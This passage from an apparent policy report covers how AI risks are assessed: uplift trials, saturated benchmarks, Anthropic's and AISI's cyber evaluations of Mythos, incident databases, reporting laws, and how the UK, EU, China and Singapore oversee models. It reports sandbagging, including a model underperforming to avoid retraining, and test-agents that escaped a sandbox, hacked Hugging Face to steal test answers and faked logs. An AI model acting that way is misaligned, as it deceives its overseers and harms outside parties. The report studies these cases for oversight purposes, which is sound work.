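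A developer that wants to know what its own release adds may give the control group an existing AI model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took this approach in November for Beam, a model with published weights. Ten people used Beam and ten used an existing open model. The test involved no laboratory work, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Groups this small can detect only very large effects. If each person either passed or failed, four passes in one group and none in the other would not be significant on the usual two-sided test.

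Comparing a new model only with existing ones hides any cumulative increase in risk. A better trial would have three groups, one using only the internet, one using an existing model and one using the new model. Comparing the new-model group with the internet-only group would show how much risk AI has added in total, and comparing it with the existing-model group would show how much of that comes from the new release. This design would cost more, but adding another model is comparatively cheap because most of a trial's cost goes to finding participants and equipping a laboratory.

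The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a member of the team behind it (METR, 2026), which is comparable to the cost of some leading biology benchmarks. Time was a bigger problem, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's account suggests running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict anything. This works for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can strengthen its safeguards if the next trial reveals a problem, but not for a model whose weights have been published.

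### Tests that stop working

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the highest possible score, a problem called saturation. Epoch AI found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about equal on nearly saturated benchmarks, but harder benchmarks showed a large gap. The highest possible score may be below 100%. In one popular hacking benchmark, about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely for a model to find the right one, so the highest possible score may be 95%.

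Saturation makes it especially hard to show that a model is safe. Developers could cite biology benchmark scores as a reason not to worry when models did worse than experts, but models now do better than experts, and the same benchmarks can't measure how much danger there is. AISI has responded by building harder cyber ranges with active defences, but tests that take human experts days to solve are slow and expensive to write.

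Models can also undermine a test by recognising that they are being tested or, as Bengio and colleagues report, by exploiting loopholes in the test. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. The clearest worry for capability tests is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. In an experiment published by Apollo Research in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documents about what would happen after an arithmetic test. It got 99% of the multiplication problems right when the documents said it needed a high score to be deployed, but 34% when they said a high score would lead to training that removed the skill. The experiment shows that a model can underperform when it has a reason to, but it didn't measure how often models do so in ordinary evaluations.

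Developers can partly counter a model's ability to recognise tests. They can make tests look more like real use, and they can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test, though the reasoning may leave this out. They can also suppress the activity inside the model that is associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved somewhat worse, so the ordinary tests had probably made it look slightly safer than it was.

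If testers suspect a model of sandbagging, they can briefly train it on correct answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably already had the ability. Outside assessors often lack the access this requires. A cruder check needs only the scores. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would get about 25 right, so a model that gets 5 right must be able to identify many of the correct answers and be avoiding them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored around 25.

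### The Mythos findings

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies and open-source developers because of the results of a capability evaluation. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had mostly saturated their existing benchmarks, so they asked it to look for unknown flaws in real software. This also avoided the problem of memorised answers, since nobody had published these flaws. Mythos found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one of the flaws it found was 27 years old.

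Outsiders could not check most of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of some of its findings so that people could later confirm it had not changed them. It also hired security specialists to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

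AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Who ran the model | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
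|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox | Anthropic | 181 | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 |
| Full control of Chrome's engine, 41 known flaws | Anthropic; the benchmark's designers checked the results | 21 | Other models, same scaffold: 0 |
| 898 known flaws, exploited as intended | Anthropic | 157 | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |
| 32-step simulated attack | AISI | 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |

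The two results in the last row are only weeks apart. The newer version also completed AISI's other cyber range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had managed before. An assessment can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

Epoch AI later reviewed all the public evidence and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance was clear in exploiting flaws but much less clear in finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found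 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

There was much less evidence on how much the model would help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening for a way into a system and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote with no control group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

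Harm also depends on how quickly people fix their software. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real damage comes from flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet fixed. A model that builds attacks quickly gives those users less time to fix the flaws, even if it never finds a new one. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first, so its capability scores alone cannot show whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

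Epoch AI found problems with some of the benchmark comparisons that sceptics cited to argue that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. Some used an early version of Mythos, and others used benchmarks too easy to separate the two models. Sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe after its release, but a few weeks without one is weak evidence because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice an attack for months.

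Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, without measuring uplift or harm. That was reasonable, because a restriction can be lifted later and the first users were companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software the model could help repair. A controlled trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would have taken far too long, since Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, by June.

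## Watching systems after release

Some failures are too rare for testers to find before release. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases in that time. Other harms develop slowly. A teenager may take months to become dependent on an AI companion, far longer than companies usually spend testing a finished model.

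Harm also depends on how people set a model up. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions, varying the evidence they received, how they looked up information and how much computing they could use. These conditions affected every measure of safety more than the choice of model family did. When a hospital connects a well-tested model to its own records, it therefore creates a new system that has not yet been tested.

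### What incident databases count

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are news stories. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November to January. By mid-November the newest entry was number 1828, up 210 from the end of July. The security blog RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

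Part of this growth comes from the editors' own work. One editor, Atherton, noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence came from Kosovo. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

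The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. Another reading showed about 17,048, even though its newest entry was two days later, so small changes in the total mean little.

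The OECD's monitor can count a public warning as a hazard. In one September week, its entries included a speech by the UN human rights chief and a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive, neither of which harmed anyone. It will miss a person who loses money to a cloned voice and tells nobody. The OECD acknowledges that it probably sees only a subset of cases, and plans to add court rulings and direct submissions.

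News counts of AI incidents depend on journalists' attention as well as on harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes, and the share going to some of them is shrinking. Those harms may have become rarer, or too common to be newsworthy. The OECD's monitor also shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news, but this is not evidence that AI is getting safer. A surge in coverage of product launches would lower the share even if just as many people were harmed.

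### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose a benefits agency's chatbot has 2 million conversations in its first year, and claimants report 40 cases in which wrong advice cost them money. In the second year, use triples to 6 million conversations and reports double to 80. Reports per million conversations have fallen by a third, from 20 to about 13. Both the total and the rate matter to the agency, because twice as many people are asking for compensation even though the average conversation seems to have become safer.

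That conclusion assumes that people who are harmed are equally likely to report it in both years. If 10% of them reported it in the first year, the true number of harms was 400, or 200 per million conversations. The reporting rate could then rise because of press coverage, or fall because the complaints form is hard to find.

| Share of harms reported in year two | True harms in year two | Harms per million conversations | Change from year one |
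|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 67 | Down two thirds |
| 10% | 800 | 133 | Down one third |
| 5% | 1,600 | 267 | Up one third |

The rate will also fall if most of the new users only ask about opening hours, even though the chatbot is no better at advising people on their claims. The agency should therefore count the conversations in which bad advice could cost someone money. No one can calculate even a rough rate from the AI Incident Database, because its entries range from robotaxi crashes to fake celebrity endorsements and have no common measure of use.

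The agency could check a random sample of conversations to find out which row of the table is right. But at 133 harms per million, its staff would have to read about 150,000 conversations to find 20 harms.

### What developers can see

Developers can use software to read large numbers of conversations. In a privacy-preserving usage study, a model summarises each conversation without the personal details, groups the summaries by subject, and shows staff only the groups above a minimum size. This reveals common uses that nobody planned for. It can also hide rare misuse, because the conversations of five people planning a crime may form a group too small to be shown.

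Usage data can give a rate as well as a count. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed. Some would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have received good advice. Outsiders also cannot check how the company classified the conversations.

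Developers publish misuse reports too, such as Anthropic's 2025 accounts of North Korean job fraud and Chinese espionage. These explain how an attack worked in far more detail than a news story usually can. But they cover only the abuse a company noticed and chose to disclose, and an increase in reported cases may just mean the company hired more investigators. Neither kind of study covers people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

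### Field trials and surveys

A field trial compares people who use a system in their ordinary work with similar people who don't. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a trial covering 39,849 clinic visits, in which clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The researchers detected no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, but patients in the two groups reported doing about equally well. The trial is good evidence that AI reduced errors but much weaker evidence that it improved patients' health. Trials like this are scarce, and the same paper reports that only 5% of studies of medical language models use real patient data.

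*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* describes a much larger medical study, in which Hippocratic AI had 6,234 American nurses and doctors check the output of its own healthcare system. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reports that they evaluated 307,038 calls. At that scale, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 calls should turn up about three times. But the clinicians judged what the system said and did not measure what happened to patients afterwards, so despite its name, the study is closer to a very large safety test than to a field trial.

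Surveys can reach people whose experiences never appear in a company's records or a newspaper. They are most useful when researchers ask a random sample about specific events, such as whether a chatbot's advice cost them money in the past year. Many surveys measure feelings instead. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 31% were worried about generative AI and 27% were optimistic, but these figures don't show how many had been harmed. Even a good survey misses people who never learned that AI was involved, such as job applicants rejected by a program.

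### Reports required by law

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. California introduced it in 2025 through SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto of SB 1047. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident,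 so a company that monitors its models badly can discover an incident late and still meet the deadline.

The definition is also narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

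The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. A single death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious damage to property counts as a serious incident. But the definition requires harm to have already happened, so developers might not have to report an alarming near miss.

### A warning that came too late

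In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one unreleased. It had switched off some safeguards and cut the agents off from the internet. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, and some faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

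KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Yet OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local adds that the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded, so it is unclear whether the signs in May were strong enough to justify stopping the tests. But OpenAI's monitoring did not prevent the attack, and the models could harm outsiders before any public release.

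A state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The emergency office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That concern is reasonable, because officials could miss serious incidents among many minor reports. But SB 53 requires so little information that reporting near misses as well would take companies little effort. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem, and that officials have powers to investigate the worst cases. The full report would state how long the company took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

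In response to the incident, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting proposals, which would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. As of late November, these were still recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

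### Tracing a harm to a model

An investigator first has to establish that AI was involved, which is hard when a person could have made the fake video or written the fraudulent email. The investigator then has to identify the model, usually from account records, payment details and the developer's logs. In late October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into Epoch AI's website and impersonated people. Trajectory said the agents used publicly available frontier models, but Epoch AI declined to name any because it had not verified which were used. Investigators should also collect records that the agents could not alter, such as those kept by the victim, because logs can be faked, as they were in the OpenAI case.

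Even a complete log may not show that the model made a difference. The AI Incident Database has an entry on a claim that ChatGPT helped someone plan a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The conversations can show what the user asked and what the chatbot answered. To judge how much the answers contributed, investigators would also need to know what the attacker had already planned and what information was easy to find elsewhere. Courts can weigh such evidence in a single case, but a simple count of incidents doesn't reflect it.

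### What can still be undone

A developer that hosts its own model can block an account, add a filter or restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it was too flattering. Withdrawing a whole model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, is more disruptive because other companies' products may depend on it. None of these measures can recover stolen files or erase a sexual image that people have already copied.

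A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but it cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch. A state's power to order a shutdown would have the same limit. Monitoring is still useful for warning defenders and for deciding what to do with the next model.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first host the model and watch how people use it for several months. The developer would learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. However, this may underestimate misuse, because criminals who know they are being watched can wait until the weights are available to download.

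## How governments organise the assessment

Developers hold the unreleased models, the usage records and most of the test results. A government that wants to assess a model therefore needs either the developer's consent or a law requiring cooperation. The UK relies on consent, the EU and China have passed laws, and Singapore mostly helps companies test their own products. The table shows these arrangements as of early December 2026.

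| Jurisdiction | Who tests | Legal power | Access | When | Who pays | What is published | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A state institute | None over models | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes including versions that do not refuse | Before release if the developer agrees, and afterwards | Taxpayers | Selected results | Nobody; the developer decides |
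| European Union | Developers; the AI Office can check | Demand information and access, order changes or withdrawal, impose fines | Online interfaces and source code | Developers before release; the AI Office mainly afterwards | Developers pay for their tests, the EU for its own | A summary of training data; most reports on models stay private | The developer, if the AI Office orders it to |
| China | The provider or a firm it hires; regulators check | Refuse registration or take a service offline | The service and its documents | Before public launch | Mostly the provider | Names of registered services | The provider, before it can launch |
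| Singapore | Companies and testers they choose | No general AI law; sector rules apply | Whatever the company allows | Mostly before a product goes live | Mostly companies | Guides, tools and case studies | The company, or a sector regulator in its own field |
| United States (federal) | A testing centre in the Commerce Department | No general law that requires testing | Agreements with five developers, including versions with weaker safeguards | Before and after release | Taxpayers | Selected results | The developer, though the White House has decided who gets some new models |

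The American row draws on NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* and Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025 the EU had nine of fifteen process measures fully in place and the UK had only one, its institute. The difference has since grown, because the EU gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. California has meanwhile legislated on both. Counting laws is still a poor way to judge how much a government knows, because the UK has published more test results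 on dangerous capabilities than the EU has.

### The United Kingdom: testing by consent

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of a government department, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also note that it attracts good technical staff although companies pay more. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, several of which use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

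When developers consent to testing, they can give assessors very deep access. For example, OpenAI supplied model versions that did not refuse requests for AISI's tests of its biological safeguards. Companies may be more willing to share such sensitive versions with testers who cannot fine them. AISI can also start testing before release, when the developer can still change the model without disrupting customers.

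The arrangement is weakest after AISI finds a risk. If its testers conclude that an unreleased model gives a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen, they tell the developer, which may delay the model, add a filter, or disagree and release it anyway. No British authority has a specific power to stop the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company's assessment differs from the government's.

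Access to new models came into doubt on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep them from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (City AM, 25 September), attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

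Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It said that access was at first limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute had not received the model but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The official's account and de Zoete's can both be true if American agencies tested first and AISI still had some time before the launch. The request therefore concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban, but developers release models so soon after finishing them that the second tester may have no time left.

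The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld its model before the first report, so the real interruption was probably longer. The reversal allows companies to share their models early but does not require them to.

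The companies' own government intervened, and AISI had no agreement or law to rely on in response. AISI's relations with the companies do not seem to have been the problem, since De Zoete described them as strong during the dispute.

A British law would have been of limited help. If it had covered only models on sale in the UK, it would not have applied to one that Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If it had also covered models not sold in the UK, Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from two governments and would probably have obeyed the American one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most firms developing advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

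The government has nevertheless started to look for legal powers. In mid-October, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government intended to adjust existing legislation and improve its response to incidents. Days later, it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The obvious way to enforce this power against a foreign company is to threaten to block its British sales, but doing so would also cut British users off from its products. The threat is believable if a model is dangerous, but much less so if a company is merely slow to answer.

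New powers could also make companies less candid with AISI. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. One option is to give the powers to a separate regulator and keep AISI as its technical adviser. But companies would know that AISI's findings might reach the regulator, so this would only partly preserve their candour.

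Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access to unreleased models. They suggest it help build up British testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify, and do more research on tracing what AI agents have done. The firms would be useful to a hospital or power company that wants a product tested before buying it. They would not replace tests of unreleased models, because private testers, like AISI, need the developer's permission.

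The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not need anyone's permission to test a model with published weights. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such results help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### The European Union: duties backed by fines

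The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for testing. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documents and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

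These duties are broad, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. Developers who follow its safety chapter write down in advance which risks they would accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model around its launch. They normally also bring in outside evaluators, although the Code allows exceptions, for instance when no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not.

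The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all this. Developers do not need its approval to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to act against them, for example if it doubts a developer's assurance that a model cannot help with a biological attack.

1. It can demand the test results and other documents.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access, if necessary to the source code.
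3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. It can impose a fine for breaking the rules or for refusing to cooperate.

A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process from outside. If its members suspect a systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, which gives the Office grounds for an evaluation. Some of the same experts may then carry out the evaluation. The panel is a useful safeguard if the regulator becomes too comfortable with the companies it supervises, but its experts will have trouble spotting dangers that appear only in a company's private results.

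The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for a developer with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. He gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit for these refusals at 3% too. The difference matters because a developer with something to hide would refuse a test if the fine for refusing were lower than the fine for failing.

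The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice and reserves formal powers for when these are not enough. Most regulators work this way, and a developer may explain a problem more fully in a meeting than through its lawyers. But the AI Office may also have too few staff to use its powers more often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that will use them. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. A unit of 36 can question several developers at once, but it could hardly carry out evaluations like AISI's on every major release.

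When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about this and urged the AI Office to be more active. The break-in became public shortly before the new powers took effect, so it is not a fair test of them. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints, for confidential reports from people who work with AI developers, and for companies that build on a model and have not received the information they are due.

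Lawmakers have also changed parts of the timetable. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but leaves the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule. With the new dates reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the sequence is now:

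- **2 August 2025:** duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce those duties.
- **2 December 2026:** a ban begins on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 August 2027:** general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems begin.
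- **2 August 2028:** the same rules begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

For at least another year, the EU will supervise the models more closely than many of their most sensitive uses. For harms like discrimination in hiring, the uses need the closer supervision, because the harm depends on how an employer sets up the system. Focusing on the models makes more sense for cyberattacks and biological misuse, where the danger comes from the model's abilities. In the meantime, regulators can act under other laws. In January 2026, for example, the Commission began investigating X under its rules for online platforms over sexual images made with its Grok tool.

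### China: assessment before public launch

China acted unusually early. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, three Chinese agencies approved rules on "deep synthesis", their term for text, images, sound and video made or altered by AI. The rules took effect in January 2023. Providers had to check users' identities and label content that might mislead people, and users who altered someone's face or voice had to get that person's consent.

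The definition covered chatbots, but the rules mainly addressed deepfakes and contained little about what goes into a large language model. So in April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, published a draft of separate measures on generative AI. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version, in force from August 2023, calls for effective steps to improve the data, and exempts research and other uses not offered to the public in China. It is also labelled "interim". Collingridge would have approved, since the regulators found a mistake within months and corrected it easily.

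Under China's 2023 measures, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must assess its security and register it before launch. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the tests. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The risks tested include discrimination and breaches of privacy and commercial secrets, as well as content that conflicts with "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes their names but not their test results.

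A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That standard may be reasonable for insults or factual errors, but it is far too lenient for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, because a single usable answer can be enough. The test also combines political censorship with safety, so a foreign government cannot infer from a model's registration that the model is safe by that government's own definition.

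Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to other dangers. Their AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, is non-binding guidance that covers weapons misuse and the loss of human control over AI. Detailed labelling rules that came into force the same month require visible labels on AI-made content and hidden markers in the files.

Whether acting early worked depends on what it was meant to achieve. Chinese companies now lead in models with published weights, so it did not cripple the industry. It may have slowed them at first. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the measures took effect. Early action also gave officials a register, a test procedure and several years of practice. The first attempt at labelling was evidently not enough, since the government needed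 much more detailed rules less than three years later.

China's experience is good evidence that a government can regulate early, revise its rules and keep a strong industry, but there is very little evidence on whether the rules reduced harm. China publishes no series of incidents that would allow a comparison with the years before, and the technology has changed so much that such a comparison would be hard to interpret. The rules also leave a large gap. They apply to services for the Chinese public, so a company that publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download may not need the same assessment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worries about these models because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

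### Singapore: help with testing, few obligations

Singapore has no general AI law. IMDA, the agency behind its red-teaming events, also publishes guidance and free testing tools. In 2025 it ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

This approach focuses on finished applications. For example, a hospital that wants a system to summarise patients' records needs to know whether the summaries omit an allergy. A testing firm can compare summaries with real records and ask doctors which omissions would be dangerous. A developer's general safety report or an AISI hacking test will not provide this information. Testing firms also learned from the pilot what customers need, while the methods were still too immature to write into law.

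Singapore's testing is voluntary, which is its main weakness. Companies that take testing seriously are the most likely to take part, careless ones can stay away, and none has to publish a bad result. Singapore therefore still depends on other laws, including financial and health regulation, and has passed new ones where a harm was specific enough. In 2024, for example, it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections.

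Light rules also carry less risk for Singapore than they would for the United States. Few frontier developers are based in Singapore, so it can rely on American and British testing for the most dangerous capabilities and focus its own effort on applications. This is a sensible division of labour for a small country, but it fails if every country relies on others to do that testing.

### Evidence that crosses borders

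Most countries have no institute able to test a frontier model, but they can read the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. Specialists draft the chapters from existing research, and outside reviewers and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comment on them. The writers keep control of the text, whereas government delegates approve the summaries of the best-known climate change reports line by line. The writers' control makes it harder for a government to remove an awkward finding, but easier for it to disown the report.

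The report describes risks and ways to reduce them, but recommends no policies. Its sponsors disagree about regulation, so recommendations would probably have meant fewer participating countries or advice too vague to use. The National Academies' distinction between assessing and managing risk is also a reason, in principle, to leave recommendations out. Voters can hold a minister, but not a panel of scientists, responsible for judging which risks are acceptable.

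The drawback is that nobody has to respond to the report, so a minister can welcome it and change nothing. It also can't include results that companies keep to themselves, and it goes out of date quickly. The second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Claude Mythos Preview changed what was known about AI and hacking. Short updates between editions reduce the delay but don't supply the missing results.

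In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and its remit excludes military uses. Its work overlaps a good deal with Bengio's report. The panel's main advantage is that countries with no AI industry helped create it and have members on it, which may make them more willing to trust its findings.

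Neither body tests models. The closest thing to shared testing is a network of government institutes that works on common evaluation methods. Christoph notes that its members include the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea. Common methods would let one country use another's results instead of repeating the work. But the dispute over British access arose between two members, so agreeing on methods does not ensure that every member gets access to the models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes the UK will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

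### Independence and access

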